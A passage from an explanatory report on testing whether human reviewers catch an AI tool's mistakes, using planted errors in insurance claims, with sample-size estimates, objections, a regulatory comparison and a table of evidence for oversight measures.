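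If the insurer plants 100 errors and she catches 70, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. Collecting 100 natural errors would take about 10,000 claims, and somebody would have to recheck them all to find the errors she missed.

However, 100 planted errors among 1,000 claims would raise the error rate from 1% to about 10%. In the experiment with cluttered pictures, volunteers caught 84% of the tools when 10% of the pictures contained one, and 70% when 1% did. A test with that many errors can therefore make a reviewer look better than she normally is. If the insurer spreads the 100 planted errors over 10,000 claims, the rate only doubles to about 2%, but at 40 claims a day the test takes more than a year.

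The insurer could avoid the problem by planting errors permanently. Reviewers would then keep working at the higher error rate, and if they can't tell planted errors from real ones, they should catch more of the real ones too.

Even 100 planted errors per person are too few to distinguish assessors with similar catch rates. If one assessor catches 70 of 100 and another catches 80, the 10-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 22 points, so chance could explain it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, the insurer would need about 290 planted errors per assessor.

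Smaller tests can still show which of the easier-to-collect measures predict good oversight. Suppose the assessors' true catch rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 planted errors each, the observed catch rates would have a reliability of about 0.7. That is too low for decisions about one person's job, but with 200 assessors it is enough to show whether trust, override rates or WOA are related to catching errors. The insurer should collect those three measures before planting the errors, so that the test doesn't affect them.

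The insurer must also count the correct recommendations that the assessor rejects, because an assessor who sends every claim for review will catch all 100 planted errors. A fair test therefore mixes the planted errors with claims on which the insurer knows the tool is right, which gives both rates that d′ requires.

### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. A manager who invents mistakes will probably think of obvious ones, such as a £40,000 repair bill for a broken mirror, while the tool's own mistakes may be plausible and occur mainly on unusual cars. The best remedy is to reuse errors the tool has made. This leaves out the errors nobody has noticed, which may be the most important.

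Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If every planted claim has a round number or arrives on a Monday morning, an assessor could catch them all and still miss the real errors. A useful check is to compare how often she catches planted errors with how often she catches the real errors found in later audits. If the rates are 90% and 40%, the tests are too easy to recognise or too easy to solve.

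Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and any that reviewers miss have to be stopped before they do harm. An insurer can withdraw a fake payment before the money leaves the account. A hospital would have to be far more careful with a fake prescription, and might instead test doctors on past cases in separate sessions, although doctors who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. Staff may also resent what seems like a trap, which is a good reason to tell them that tests take place, but not when.

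*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a similar difficulty for regulators. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while tests with real people in many settings need a lot of resources. A regulator could perhaps use a checklist for every system and require tests with planted errors only where a missed mistake could do serious harm.

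The hardest problem is that many decisions can't quickly be judged right or wrong. An insurer can test reviewers by planting a wrong sum or a photograph of the wrong car, because everyone agrees that these are errors. A child-welfare agency can plant a score calculated from false records, but it can't plant a misjudgment about whether a family will be safe in two years, because nobody knows the answer yet. Planted errors show whether reviewers notice known kinds of error. To find out whether they catch errors of judgment, organisations have to wait for outcomes or ask independent experts to review the same cases, and the experts may disagree.

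### The evidence for each measure

| Measure | Outcome studied | Evidence found | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Monitoring and intervention | Muir and Moray found less monitoring with more trust; British rail signallers with less trust intervened more, but monitoring showed no link | Weak: small groups, and neither finding concerns errors caught |
| Override rate | Quality of decisions | Hoffman, Kahn and Li found worse hires where managers made more exceptions; Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most judges' overrides lowered accuracy and a few judges' raised it | Fairly strong that frequent overrides of a good tool tend to hurt; weak as a guide to one person |
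| Usage log | Skill without the tool | Budzyń and colleagues found lower unaided detection after AI arrived | Suggestive: no control group, and no comparison of heavy and light users |
| WOA | Errors caught at work | No known study | None |
| Catch rate on planted errors, with false alarms | Errors caught and right outputs spoiled | Long use in airports; experiments with radiologists and other doctors | Strong for errors like those planted; uncertain for unfamiliar errors and matters of judgment |
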